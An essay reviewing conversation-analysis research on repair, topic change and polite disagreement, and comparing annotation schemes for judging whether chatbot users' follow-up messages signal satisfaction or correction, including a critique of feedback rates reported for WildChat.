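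Chat also has a kind of follow-up that the four forms don't describe well. An answer in conversation is usually information or a decision, whereas a chatbot's answer is often a text, a program or a chart that the user keeps working with. A user who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" could be finishing the original request or making a new one, and annotators have to choose which. The request doesn't query the chart, dispute it or take up a topic from it.

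Occasionally, the follow-up is what the user wanted all along. In a recording from a university common area, Mark asks Owen whether he has a games console. Owen says he has a PS3, and Mark says, "you should bring it over sometime." Mark's first question prepared for this request. A user who asks "Do you know R?" and then pastes in some code is doing the same. The second message shows that "yes" was a usable answer, but it is almost no evidence of how well the system knows R.

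### Changing the subject

People can also move away from an answer's topic, either abruptly or gradually. In *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*, Yang (2019) studied both in recorded phone calls.

Speakers sometimes signal an abrupt change of topic. Joy has been remarking on how much Lesley's son has grown when she says, "Anyway what I'm phoning for", and turns to the contents of an envelope. Other abrupt changes are unmarked. Lesley promises her mother that she'll get her daughter to make a cushion cover, the two exchange a few closing words, and the mother asks, "Are you teaching this week?" In speech, abrupt changes usually come near the start or end of a conversation or after a topic has wound down, which makes them easier to recognise.

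Gradual drift is harder to spot, because no single turn changes the subject. Jefferson (1984), in *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters*, studied how people get from a trouble to something more cheerful. Yang sets out her pattern as five steps and finds that it also fits more ordinary talk, such as another call between Lesley and her mother:

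1. Someone sums up the current topic. The mother has reported a hailstorm, and calls it terrible weather for the time of year.
2. Someone moves to a side matter. Lesley says that the flowers aren't coming out.
3. The other person joins in, which settles the talk on the side matter. They compare daffodils and crocuses.
4. Someone says something that belongs to the side matter but could lead elsewhere. Lesley has run out of manure for her roses, but Mark is coming home tomorrow and can mix some more.
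5. The talk moves on to the new topic. They discuss Mark's journey and how awful it is to get up early to travel.

Yang illustrates the pattern with only three extracts, which is enough to show that it occurs outside talk about troubles but not how often.

At each step, speakers tie what they say to what came before. They repeat a word, use a pronoun such as "it", or leave out words the listener can fill in. When her mother mentions the daffodils in her garden, Lesley says only, "Oh I haven't." Speakers can also mention another item of the same kind, as the two do with crocuses and snowdrops.

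Whether two things are of the same kind depends on what people are doing. Olguín (2026), in *Topic*, repeats an example from one of Harvey Sacks's lectures in which someone hoping to rent a flat says, "I have a fourteen year old son." The landlord says that's all right, but when the applicant adds, "I also have a dog", the landlord says, "Oh, I'm sorry." The son and the dog belong together here as possible obstacles to renting. Users rely on such links when they write "what about children?", and a reader has to know the purpose of the request to see what children are being added to.

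Even specialists find topic hard to define, and Schegloff, in *The organization of sequences as a source of coherence*, was wary of using it to explain what holds a conversation together. Yang recounts Schegloff's example of a caller who asks to borrow a BB gun. The two discuss at length which gun the caller wants and why before the other person says, "I'll bring you my good one." The request is pending throughout, even as the talk wanders. In the same way, a chatbot user might ask for a wedding speech and then for the price of hiring a marquee, which are different topics but part of planning the same wedding.

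### How well markers reveal a new topic

Riou (2017), in *Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation*, measured how reliably speakers mark a change of topic. Riou divided 90 minutes of talk between 12 friends and relatives into 2,606 units and found that 212 of them started a new topic. A second coder independently coded a third of the material, and agreement between the two coders was substantial (kappa = 0.73).

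A quarter of the units that started a new topic were questions, compared with 8% of the rest. But because most units continue the current topic, only 52 of the 243 questions in the data, or about 21%, started a new one.

Riou then compared three clues in 450 units that were suitable for measuring pitch:

| Clue | Effect on the odds of a new topic | Use in a chat log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unit is a question | 4.6 times higher | Little, since most requests to a chatbot are questions or instructions anyway |
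| The speaker's pitch ranges more widely | 4.0 times higher | None |
| The unit opens with a marker such as "oh", "well" or "anyway" | 2.5 times higher | Some, if users type them |

Speakers used at least two of these clues in 40% of the units that started a new topic, compared with 8% of those that didn't. They used none in 17% of the units that started a new topic. Chat removes or weakens the two best clues, so readers have to rely mostly on what a message is about.

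### What a new topic implies about the old answer

According to Hoey, who follows Schegloff, the clearest sign that someone regards an exchange as finished is that they start another. But people also move on from exchanges that went badly. Olguín cites research showing that speakers often change the topic after a disagreement or when the other person isn't paying attention, and that shifting topic gradually helps them get away from a sensitive subject. Listeners who could correct a mistake also sometimes let it pass, as Jefferson (2007) describes in *Abdicated Other Correction*.

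A user who goes from a rainfall chart to a question about train tickets may have been happy with the chart or given up on it. The new question shows only that the user has stopped pursuing the chart for now, so counting it as either approval or a complaint would be a mistake.

The message is more informative if the user comments on the old answer before moving on. *The use of interlocking multi-unit turns in topic shifts* examines phone calls in which a speaker responds to the old topic and opens a new one in the same turn, with an audible breath between the two parts. A user who types "Perfect, thanks. Now, how do I get a refund on a train ticket?" does much the same, and only the opening words are evidence about the chart.

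Users can also return to an earlier topic. Someone might sort out the train ticket and then write, "Back to the rainfall, why did you use averages?" The user still had a problem with the chart when they changed the subject, even though they seemed to have finished with it.

### A procedure for reading follow-ups

These findings suggest a short procedure for deciding whether a follow-up is a correction or a continuation. The procedure combines results from the research but is not itself a published test, and its accuracy on real logs is unknown.

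1. **Find what the user treats as settled.** Pronouns, missing words and phrases like "the second one" show which parts of the request or the answer the user is relying on.
2. **Ask whether the user is redoing the old request or presupposing the answer.** It helps to write the message out in full and see whether "instead" or "as well" fits better. A user who wants something instead may be rejecting the answer, while one who wants something as well probably isn't.
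3. **Read on.** The system's next reply shows how it took the follow-up, and the user's response to that reply may show whether it took it correctly.

Here are the first two steps applied to six made-up cases:

| Request and answer | Follow-up | What the user treats as settled | "Instead" or "as well"? | Reading so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An Instagram bio for a shop | "Shorter" | That there is a bio to work on | Instead | Unclear |
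| How to sort a list, answered in JavaScript | "And in Python?" | The task | As well | Continuation |
| How much sleep people need, answered for adults | "What about children?" | The figure for adults | As well | Probably a continuation |
| A chart of rainfall by month, showing averages | "Plot the total rain that fell in each month." | Nothing in the answer | Instead | Probably a correction |
| The same chart | "Why is July so dry?" | That the chart shows a dry July | As well | A continuation, unless the user doubts the figure |
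| The same chart | "How do I get a refund on a train ticket?" | Nothing, except that the chart can wait | Neither | A continuation, with no verdict on the chart |

"And in Python?" is the easiest of the short messages to interpret. The user leaves out "how do I sort a list", which the system can recover from the request. The word "and" suggests that the user still accepts the JavaScript version. But a reader needs to check the request, because if the user had asked for Python in the first place, the same message would be a reminder that the system had used the wrong language.

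The meaning of "What about children?" similarly depends on the request. A user who asked "How much sleep do I need?" got a complete answer and is now asking about someone else. A user who asked how much sleep people need might have expected the answer to cover all ages. If the user asked about a family with a six-year-old, the system plainly left out the child.

The third step may help in the case of the dry July. Suppose the system explains that July is usually dry in that region. If the user writes "ah, makes sense", they were probably just asking. If they write "but it rained all month", they may have doubted the chart from the start.

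### Where the procedure runs out

The second step doesn't work for "Shorter", because the user wants a new version in place of the old one whether the draft was good or bad. A length limit in the original request would settle whether "Shorter" is a correction. Without one, the reader has to look at later messages. "I said one line" would point to a complaint, even though the user never mentioned one line before. "Great, now add an emoji" would show that the user liked the second bio, but they might still have disliked the first. A careful reader can record only that the user asked for a shorter bio.

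Sometimes the only later evidence is the system's next reply, which is weak evidence of what the user meant. If the system apologises for a bio that was too long, it has treated "shorter" as a complaint, but the user may have had none. In conversation, a person can respond to such an apology with "no, it was fine", as Portia did when her sister started to explain why she hadn't visited. A chatbot user has no relationship to protect and can take the shorter bio without comment. Someone reading the log might then see the undisputed apology and count a good answer as a failure.

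## Polite disagreement and corrections left unsaid

Users may also accept an answer they didn't like, or object so gently that the objection looks like praise. People do both with each other, and conversation analysts study this behaviour as part of preference organization, the way speakers build a response differently depending on whether it goes along with the previous turn.

### How people accept and refuse

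Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, illustrate preferred and dispreferred responses with a phone call in which Rose invites Bea over twice. Bea accepts an open-ended invitation, the preferred response, by saying "I would like to" before Rose has quite finished. She refuses an invitation to coffee that same morning, the dispreferred response, by saying "Well that's awfully sweet of you", that she doesn't think she can make it, and that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

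Schegloff and colleagues use "preferred" to describe how turns and sequences are organised, not the speakers' motives. Rose might have invited Bea out of duty and hoped she would say no. The refusal would still be the dispreferred response, because it doesn't go along with the invitation, and Bea would probably still have added thanks and excuses.

Anita Pomerantz gave a classic account of these wrappings in *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984), which is about how people respond to each other's opinions. Bea is answering an invitation, but her refusal has the marks that Pomerantz and other analysts describe:

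- Delay. Bea makes a sound almost at once, but her main sentence starts about three-quarters of a second after the invitation.
- The word "well".
- Something agreeable first. Bea thanks Rose, and people who disagree with an opinion often start with partial agreement, as in "yes, but".
- Weakened wording. She says that she doesn't think she can come, not that she can't.
- An account, or explanation. She has to stay near the phone.

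Sometimes a delay alone is enough to signal disagreement. In a case from Pomerantz, one person asks, "Do they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same person asks, "Nothing special?" The other says, "No. Everybody takes their turns." The first speaker seems to have taken the silence to mean that a "no" was coming, and reworded the question so that "no" would agree with it.

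A "no" at the start of a chat message can express agreement when it answers the chatbot's question. If a chatbot ends its response with "Anything you'd like to change?", the user may write "No, it's perfect."

### Do unwelcome responses come late?

Before Kendrick and Torreira's study, the evidence that refusals come late consisted mostly of single cases and small collections. Kendrick and Torreira searched 185 phone calls for requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions, and timed 195 of the responses. They coded a response as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, however grudgingly, and as a rejection otherwise. This gave 123 acceptances and 72 rejections.

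The most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and rejections. The two groups differed only among the slow responses, with 25% of rejections but 8.9% of acceptances coming after more than 700 milliseconds. Those slow responses were 18 rejections and 11 acceptances, so even after a long pause, more than a third of responses were acceptances.

An earlier study of yes-or-no questions found average gaps of about 75 milliseconds before "yes" answers and 400 before "no" answers. Kendrick and Torreira point out that a few very late "no" answers could produce this difference, even if most of them are as quick as most "yes" answers.

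They also divided the responses by wording. Some acceptances are hesitant. Joyce still has to ask her husband, so she agrees to a date by saying, "Yes as far as I know?" Some rejections are blunt. When Mark asks Nan whether she wants to go to a carnival, she says, "Oh no", followed by "I'm too tired Mark".

| | Plain wording | Softened or indirect wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | 87 responses, most often after about 275 ms | 36 responses, most often after about 500 ms |
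| Rejection | 18 responses, most often about 50 ms before the other person finished | 54 responses, most often after about 325 ms |

Delay was more closely related to how people worded their answer than to whether they accepted or refused. In both cases, they were slow to answer when they were about to qualify what they said.

The table also shows roughly how reliably softened wording signals a rejection. A reader who took every softened or indirect response as a rejection would be right 54 times out of 90 (60% precision) and would catch 54 of the 72 rejections (75% recall). "Well" at the start of a response is a more precise sign but a rarer one. Rejections made up 78% of the responses that started with "well", compared with 37% of all responses, but only 29% of rejections started that way.

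These figures can't be applied directly to chat logs, because an invitation calls for a yes or a no, but users don't have to comment on a chatbot's answer. Even responses to invitations were hard to code. An assistant who recoded a fifth of them as acceptances or rejections agreed with the researchers 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69.

A long pause can make a speaker sound reluctant even when they agree. Kendrick and Torreira describe experiments by Felicia Roberts and colleagues, who played people scripted phone calls in which someone agreed to a request. In one experiment, the pause before the agreement ranged from 200 to 1,200 milliseconds, and listeners rated how willing the speaker sounded. The ratings didn't differ significantly for pauses of up to 700 milliseconds, but dropped between 700 and 800.

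### Hinting at a mistake

Correcting someone is more delicate than declining an offer. Because of the preference for self-correction, listeners who know the right word often just point to the wrong one and let the speaker fix it. In a recording from the 1977 study by Schegloff and colleagues, Ken mentions "that waiter over there". Al asks "Wait-er?", Ken says "Waitress, sorry", and Al, who evidently knew the word all along, says, "That's better."

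Listeners who do supply the correction often present it as a guess or a joke. A group hears birds, Ben calls them pigeons, and Bill says, "Quail, I think." Ben then tells him flatly, "No that's not quail, that's a pigeon." Ben can be blunt because Bill offered a guess, which invites correction. Schegloff and colleagues found that many of the unsoftened corrections in their recordings came after guesses like Bill's. A chatbot that asks "You wanted monthly averages, right?" may therefore get plainer corrections than one that delivers the averages without asking.

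They also give a practical reason why corrections are rare. A listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it can usually reply to it, and most people just reply. A correction interrupts a conversation that could have continued, so the other person may take it as disagreement. Similarly, if a chatbot gets a film's release year wrong but names the right actor, the user can use the name and ignore the year.

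The preference may be weaker when the person being corrected is still learning. Schegloff and colleagues noticed that parents seem to correct children fairly freely, and thought the same might be true of beginners of any age, though they based this on passing observation and a small amount of recorded talk. An accountant who regards a chatbot as a novice at tax law might correct it as bluntly as they would a trainee.

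If these habits carry over to chat, users should hedge more when an answer is false than when the system has misread their request. A user who writes "No, I meant totals" is repairing their own request, which people do all the time, whereas one who writes "No, it's Anna" is correcting someone else. This prediction comes from research on speech and would need testing on chat logs.

### Mistakes that listeners let pass

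Listeners may also say nothing about an error. In her 2007 paper on such cases, Jefferson describes a call in which Claire is explaining to Sara why it was hard to arrange a bridge game. Claire says that Sara has a class on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Friday, and Sara says "Mm hm". Claire then corrects herself to Thursday, and Sara says "Mm hm" again.

In another call, Helen complains to her son Edgar that his gardener won't do what he wants, "twice a week with you and twice a week with me". She means twice a month. Edgar starts "Well we", Helen corrects herself, and he starts again with "Well we've got to".

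Jefferson calls this abdicated other-correction. The listener could correct the mistake, and perhaps should, but lets it go. By giving the same response before and after the correction, Sara and Edgar treat the mistake as unimportant, which also makes it seem reasonable that they didn't correct it.

In a third call, Alice refers to her friend Fran's family as "Larry's folks", though Larry is Alice's husband. Fran says "Yeah" twice. After Alice corrects herself, Fran says "Yeah" again, then adds, "I know what you mean." Jefferson thinks this remark is the standard excuse for not correcting someone. She calls the excuse plausible but absurd, because people can only correct a mistake if they know what the speaker meant.

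Three recorded cases are too few to show how often this happens, but Jefferson herself missed it at first. She took Sara and Edgar for "innocent" listeners, who had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and only later noticed that both mistakes were about the listener's own affairs. If a leading expert on conversation can miss this with a detailed transcript, someone labelling chat logs will often miss it too.

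The labeller also has less evidence than Jefferson had. She found these cases because the speakers corrected themselves a moment later. If Claire hadn't corrected herself, Sara's "Mm hm" would have looked like ordinary agreement. A chatbot that hasn't detected its mistake won't correct it, so the log may contain only the wrong answer and the user's "ok, thanks".

Jefferson suspects that the listeners weren't paying close attention. By then, Sara and Edgar were both saying little more than "yes" and "mm hm" while the other person talked. Users might likewise skim a long answer. Some will notice a mistake and ignore it, others will never see it, and the log will look the same in both cases.

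### Corrections slipped in without comment

People can also correct a word simply by using the right one. Albert and de Ruiter describe an example that Jefferson found in a shop. A customer refers to "wales", the salesman replies using "threads", and the two then settle on "threads". Jefferson called this embedded correction. In an exposed correction, the conversation stops while the speakers deal with the word.

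Suppose a chatbot describes rainfall figures in centimetres, but the user's table was in millimetres. The user then asks, "Which month had the most millimetres of rain?" This looks like a continuation because it asks a new question about the same data, but it also contains the right unit. A program that searches for "no" or "I meant" would not detect a correction.

But the user may not have meant to correct anything. They might have overlooked "centimetres" and used the unit they already had in mind. A labeller can check the table and record that the answer gave the wrong unit, but can't tell from the follow-up whether the user noticed.

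### What typing removes

A call between Emma and Margy shows how tone and pauses can reveal reluctance. Margy wants help with some bookkeeping, and Emma offers to come after she has had her soup and salad and made some calls. Margy waits a full second, says "Well", pauses again and says "Okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma hears the reluctance and asks, "Do you have to have it done now?" Emma would have had fewer signs of it if Margy had typed "Well, okay", and might have missed it if Margy had typed only "ok".

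Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, reviews research on how each step away from face-to-face talk removes some of the resources that people use for repair. He concludes that people now catch fewer misunderstandings, though the review contains no new measurements to show that. For polite disagreement, the losses are uneven:

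| Mark in speech | What remains in a chat log |
| --- | --- |
| Delay | Almost nothing, since the time before a message includes reading and typing |
| Tone of voice | Little, apart from punctuation, capitals and emoji |
| "Well" or "um" | The word, if the user bothers to type it |
| Thanks or partial agreement first | The words, but some users thank the system every time |
| Weakened wording, such as "maybe" | The words, but users also soften ordinary requests |
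| An explanation | The words, but users also explain things to give the system information |

Typing "um, July?" under a rainfall chart may be a stronger sign of doubt than saying the same words on the phone, because people can say "um" without meaning to but have to choose to type it.

The polite phrases that remain are harder to interpret. Seeing how the same user writes when nothing is wrong would help a reader judge whether "thanks, but" is a sign of trouble. Another "thanks" from a user who starts every message that way gives no information, but the word may mean more from someone who has typed only commands until then.

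### Two ways to misread a hedge

Suppose a user asks for a letter to their landlord about a £600 deposit, and the draft says £900. The user writes, "This is great, thank you! Maybe just double-check the amount?" This is a correction, but a program that scores the tone of messages would probably count the exchange as a success. The praise may still be sincere, since the rest of the letter could be excellent.

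Another user gets a good letter and writes: "Sorry to be a pain, but could you possibly do one for my flatmate too, if that's okay?" The apology, the "but", the "possibly" and the "if that's okay" all soften a request for a second letter, and nothing is wrong with the first letter. A program that counts hedges would flag this message as a correction and might miss the previous user's message.

People hedge when they ask for things as well as when they disagree. Goodwin (1983), in *Aggravated Correction and Disagreement in Children's Conversations*, contrasts two requests for a tool, "You using the wire cutters now?" and "Gimme the wire cutters!" The first is softer, but neither implies that anyone has made a mistake.

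It is therefore safer to check what the hedge applies to. In the first message, "maybe" applies to a figure in the draft, which a reader can compare with the request. In the second, "possibly" applies to a new letter. The test from the previous section gives the same result, because the first user wants a different amount *instead* and the second wants another letter *as well*.

The reader also needs to check what the system said last. Many chatbot answers end with an offer, such as "Would you like me to add a trend line?" The reply "Hmm, maybe not, thanks" has the same hesitation and softening as Bea's refusal, but the user is turning down the trend line and may be happy with the chart.

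Some hedges remain as ambiguous as "Shorter" was. A user might write "Thanks! Maybe a bit more detail on July?" because they found the answer thin or because they found it interesting.

### Not everyone softens

Not all English speakers soften disagreement. Goodwin studied over 175 sequences of correction and disagreement among Black children in an American city, focusing on the "aggravated" ones, which the children made no attempt to soften. A blunt "no" from someone used to arguing this way may signal less annoyance than a reader from another background would assume.

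Abbaschian notes that conventions for requests, refusals and warnings also differ between speech communities. People who misjudge these conventions can understand every word and still mistake what the other person is doing. The same "maybe" might be a strong objection from one user and a passing thought from another, and an annotator who shares neither user's background has to guess.

Roberts and two colleagues repeated their listening experiment with speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese, and Kendrick and Torreira cite the result as a replication. This suggests that Americans aren't the only people who hear reluctance in a long pause. But chat logs don't preserve that cue, and the experiment doesn't show how users in different countries word a complaint to a chatbot.

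### Are people this indirect with machines?

A well-known theory of politeness predicts that they shouldn't be. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed in 1987 that the need for tact depends on three things, which Abbaschian gives as a formula:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of an act that could embarrass or impose on someone, such as a criticism. It is the sum of D, the social distance between the two people; P, the hearer's power over the speaker; and R, how great an imposition their culture considers the act to be. Brown and Levinson meant the sum as an approximation. A chatbot has no obvious power over its user, and rewriting a paragraph takes it little time. On this account, we would expect W to be small and users to say what they think.

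Some users are blunt, like the one who wrote "I said YES or NO only." But the formula describes how carefully people word a criticism, and users first have to decide whether to make one.

Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, studied that decision by having all their participants talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often gives strange replies. They varied whether participants knew beforehand that the words would come from a chatbot, and how the replies reached them. Some participants read the replies on a screen, while others sat opposite a person who heard the replies through an earpiece and spoke them aloud.

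People were less likely to try to repair misunderstandings when they knew they were dealing with a chatbot or when they read the replies on a screen. They tried hardest when they faced a person and believed the words were that person's own. *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a summary from the researchers' university, LSE, says the person's presence made no difference, but the paper reports that both presence and belief had an effect.

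Ordinary chatbot use matches the experimental condition with both disadvantages, in which participants used a text screen and knew they were talking to a machine. The effect of knowing this is easier to interpret than the effect of the screen, because the replies came from the same chatbot whatever participants believed. According to LSE's description of the experiment, participants with a screen typed and the others spoke, so some may have skipped repairs because typing takes more effort, rather than because nobody was sitting opposite them.

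I would be cautious about assuming that either effect is the same size with current chatbots. People who knew Cleverbot was a program had good reason to think explaining themselves again would be pointless. Current systems can usually act on a correction, and many users need the result for work or study, so they have more reason to make one. But users can now start a new chat, edit the original request or try a different system, and none of these leaves a correction at T3.

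The experiment also measured how often people tried to repair a misunderstanding, not how tactfully they did it. Users could well be blunter with machines than with people and still correct machines less often. The corrections in a log would then be fairly easy to recognise, but they would undercount the misunderstandings.

An unsaid correction matters more for chatbots than for human listeners, who may notice a misunderstanding on their own. Pütz and Esposito argued in 2024 that chatbots deal with trouble in a conversation by using people's feedback, without understanding what is going on. If they are right, a user who doesn't object withholds the main thing the chatbot relies on to fix the problem. The next answer may then repeat the mistake, and someone reading the conversation later will find two answers that nobody disputed.

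## Turning the distinction into labels

A conversation analyst can leave open whether "Shorter" is a complaint, but someone labelling a chat log usually has to pick a category, because researchers want to count the labels or train a program on them. The standard method is dialogue-act annotation. Annotators divide a conversation into units, such as turns or clauses, and then label each unit according to what it does in the conversation. They choose the labels from a fixed list, using a manual of definitions and examples. A second annotator labels some of the same conversations independently, and the researchers measure how often the two agree.

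### The older general schemes

Daniel Jurafsky, Elizabeth Shriberg and Debra Biasca wrote the manual for one of the best-known schemes, Switchboard-DAMSL, in 1997. Annotators used it to label 1,155 phone calls between Americans who didn't know each other. They used more than 200 combinations of tags, which the researchers merged into 42 classes. Agreement was high, with a kappa of about 0.80. But more than half of the units they labeled were plain statements or sounds like "uh-huh", so the overall kappa is a poor measure of agreement on rarer acts.

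Corrections were among the rare classes. Listeners signalled that they hadn't understood, as in "Excuse me?", in about 0.1% of units. The manual also had a tag for correcting someone else's slip, but the researchers merged it into a leftover class called "other", so a program trained on the 42 classes can't pick out those corrections.

ISO 24617-2, an international standard published in 2012 and revised in 2020, is better suited to the job. Annotators can label one utterance in several dimensions at once, such as the task, feedback and social conventions like thanking. For feedback, they separate how well speakers understood what they heard from how well they think the other person understood them. Some familiar follow-ups would probably get these labels:

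| Follow-up | Likely label |
| --- | --- |
| "What?" | Negative feedback on the user's own understanding |
| "No, I meant totals." | Negative feedback on the system's understanding |
| "No, it's Anna." | Correction, which is a kind of disagreement |
| "Could you label the y-axis?" | Request |

The second and third labels separate a misread request from a wrong answer. But "feedback" in this standard is about whether someone heard, understood and dealt with an utterance. The message about the y-axis is just a request, and the annotator doesn't have to decide whether the user was disappointed. This makes the label easy to assign, but a developer can't learn from it whether the chart was any good.

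### Three schemes made for chat

Researchers who study chatbot logs have made their own schemes, in which annotators do judge the last answer. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) label "grounding acts". Grounding is how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead sort follow-ups by whether the user praises the answer or signals that it fell short, and Liu and colleagues adopted their categories.

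The third project, realsim, led by a different Liu, tests whether simulated chatbot users behave like real ones. For that comparison, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tags for requests to redo, continue or explain an answer.

| | Grounding acts | Feedback types | realsim feedback tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used by | Shaikh and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | The realsim team |
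| Signs of success | Next turn, "follow-up", acknowledgement | Positive feedback | Explicit positive feedback |
| Signs of trouble | Repair, reformulation, restart | Rephrasing; pointing out an error, with or without a correction; asking for missing information | Explicit negative feedback, regeneration request |
| Uncertain or possible trouble | Clarification, overresponse | None | Continuation request, requesting clarification, providing clarification |
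| No verdict | None | No feedback | No feedback |
| Labels per message | One | One | One or more |

"Next turn" covers any reply that the previous turn leads people to expect. "Overresponse" means giving more than was asked for, and in practice applies almost entirely to the system. "Follow-up" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, and refers to a message that builds on the previous one and asks for more.

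Similar names don't always mean the same thing. "Clarification" has a different sense in each scheme:

- For Shaikh and colleagues, a typical clarification is the question "What did you mean by that?"
- In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme, users ask for clarification when they want information that the answer left out.
- The realsim team have one tag for users who ask for an explanation and another for users who give one, as in "no I meant the book, not the movie".

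That last message is a third-position repair, and schemes also label it differently. Shaikh and colleagues would call it a repair, since their example is "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." But Liu and colleagues' instructions for a labelling program list "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" as an example of rephrasing. They also treat "rephrasing" as equivalent to Shaikh's "reformulation", which covers only messages that repeat the same request in other words. Anyone who compared the two rates would be comparing different sets of messages.

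Neither of these schemes reliably separates a misread request from a false answer. A user who writes "No, it's Anna" and one who writes "I meant the younger sister" could both be pointing out an error and supplying a correction. Only the realsim tags have a separate category for the second user.

### Longer stories and unlabelled axes

The biggest disagreement is over requests that build on an answer. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate their "follow-up" label with a user who gets the start of a story and asks, "Can you make it longer?" They reason that people who build on an answer must have understood it, so they group this message with the signs of success. Liu and colleagues count the request for a y-axis label as a complaint, although that user is also asking for a change to work they have received.

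The two teams are partly judging different things. A system can understand "Write a story" and still produce a story that is too short for this user. "Can you make it longer?" would be good evidence that the system understood and weak evidence that the user was dissatisfied, so both teams' readings would be reasonable. Problems arise when someone uses labels made for one purpose for the other. A developer who rewarded every answer that led to a "follow-up" would reward stories that users found too short, along with those they liked enough to extend.

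Liu and colleagues also define the limits of feedback in two different ways. When they compare their categories with Shaikh's, they exclude "follow-ups" from feedback. By that rule, the request for a longer story isn't feedback, and it is hard to see why the request for an axis label should be.

Another of their examples is "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They count the first two words as positive feedback and the rest as negative, but if the answer stopped at step 17 because it reached a length limit, the user may have been happy with every step. The message also breaks their rule that positive and negative feedback never overlap. Annotators give each message a single label, and when several negative types apply, they choose the one highest on a fixed list. Because of the rule against overlap, the guidelines give no such order for messages that mix positive and negative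 feedback.

The realsim team handle this message better because they have a separate tag for continuation requests and allow several tags per message. They also label what the user wants separately from any feedback. In one of their examples, a user who has received a play for small children says the words are too hard and asks for a simpler script. The annotator labels the request as a modification of existing content, however they judge the user's satisfaction.

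In realsim, a regeneration request asks for all or part of an "unsatisfactory output" to be redone, so an annotator who reads "Can you make it longer?" still has to decide whether the user found the story unsatisfactory or simply wanted more of it. None of the three schemes has a label for cases where the annotator can't tell.

### How common is feedback in WildChat?

All three teams used the WildChat log. Shaikh and colleagues estimate a 12% chance that a user's message addresses a failure of understanding. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 165 of 179 follow-ups (92%) contained feedback, most of it negative. The realsim team mixed WildChat and LMSYS conversations and gives no separate rate for WildChat.

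Both figures have problems. Shaikh and colleagues also report that 5% of user turns are reformulations and 18% are repairs, averaged over WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Each message gets one label, so the two should add up to 23%, nearly twice the 12% for WildChat alone. The 12% and 23% can both be right only if these turns were far more common in Bing Chat, at about 34% if the average weights the two logs equally.

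Another passage is hard to reconcile with the 18%. The team found that 10.7% of WildChat sessions restart a recent request, and describes this as higher than the rate of repair within a conversation. That would make sense if they had accidentally swapped the figures for repair and reformulation, but the total would still be 23%. Their table of dataset sizes doesn't resolve the discrepancy either, because it lists exactly two messages per dialogue in every dataset, too few for an analysis that looks back over up to four earlier turns.

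The 12% also depends on which messages the team counted. An opening request can't correct anything, so including it lowers the rate. WildChat conversations have 2.5 exchanges on average, and at that length, 12% of all user messages would be 20% of follow-ups.

Liu and colleagues' numbers don't quite add up either. They list 206 labelled turns in their 34 WildChat conversations, but their counts by position in the conversation total 179, and excluding the 34 opening requests doesn't explain the difference. If all 206 turns were follow-ups, 80% would contain feedback.

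Their tests of automatic labelling provide a second check. The real cases a program finds plus those it misses should equal all the feedback the human annotators found. Across both logs, this total is 67% of turns in the results for one prompt and 84% for the other, though the human labels should have been the same in both tests.

The choice of conversations probably matters more than the arithmetic. All 34 conversations have at least one follow-up, and they average more than five, whereas most WildChat conversations have none. Conversations may run longer partly because something went wrong, and problems tend to cluster. Shaikh and colleagues found that the chance of a message addressing a failure rises from 12% to 30% when the user's previous message also addressed one.

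None of this seems enough to explain a gap between 12% and 92%. Adding the 6% of user turns that Shaikh and colleagues label as clarifications raises their higher total only from 23% to 29%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from requests like the longer story and the axis label. A claim like "most follow-ups contain negative feedback" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how negative feedback was defined.

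The setting affects the rates as well. *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (2026) uses two sets of recordings in which annotators labelled repairs started by the listener, following closely related schemes. One is NoXi, seven hours of French video calls in which an expert discusses a topic with a novice. The other is eight hours of Dutch speakers sitting together and matching objects from each other's descriptions. The annotators found 47 repairs in the French calls, about 7 an hour, and 378 in the Dutch sessions, about 47 an hour.

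The types of repair also differed. In the Dutch sessions, 83% of the listeners' turns offered a possible understanding for the other person to confirm, a sensible way to check that both people meant the same object. In the French calls, nearly half were open requests like "Huh?" A chat log full of coding tasks could likewise have a different mix of corrections from one full of essays, even if the same people labelled both.

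Shaikh and colleagues' comparison with human assistants needs the same caution. They labelled MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, and found that users made repairs in only 3% of turns and reformulated in 4%. These rates are per turn, not per misunderstanding, so a system that misunderstands more often can have a higher repair rate even if its users leave a larger share of misunderstandings unrepaired. The result can therefore be consistent with the Cleverbot experiment, in which knowing that the other party was a machine made people less likely to attempt repairs.

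### How often human readers agree

If two careful people can't agree on a label, a program has no clear target. *Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025) collects agreement figures from published schemes for coding repair in recorded conversation. The table compares some of them with the figures for chat.

| What people labelled | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| **Chat logs** | |
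| Grounding acts, after discussion | 0.71 |
| Feedback or no feedback | 0.70 |
| Positive, negative or no feedback | 0.74 |
| The six feedback labels | 0.60 |
| **Recorded conversation** | |
| Repetitions, restarts and fillers such as "um" | 0.91 |
| The form of a request for clarification | 0.78 |
| The meaning of a request for clarification | 0.75 |
| The whole range of repairs | 0.76 |
| The source of the problem behind a request for clarification (German) | 0.70 |

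Agreement is highest where annotators can rely on the words, such as a repeated phrase or an "um". It is lower when they have to judge what the speaker meant or what went wrong, and the chat labels all depend on such judgements. The comparison is rough because kappa also depends on the number of categories and how common each is.

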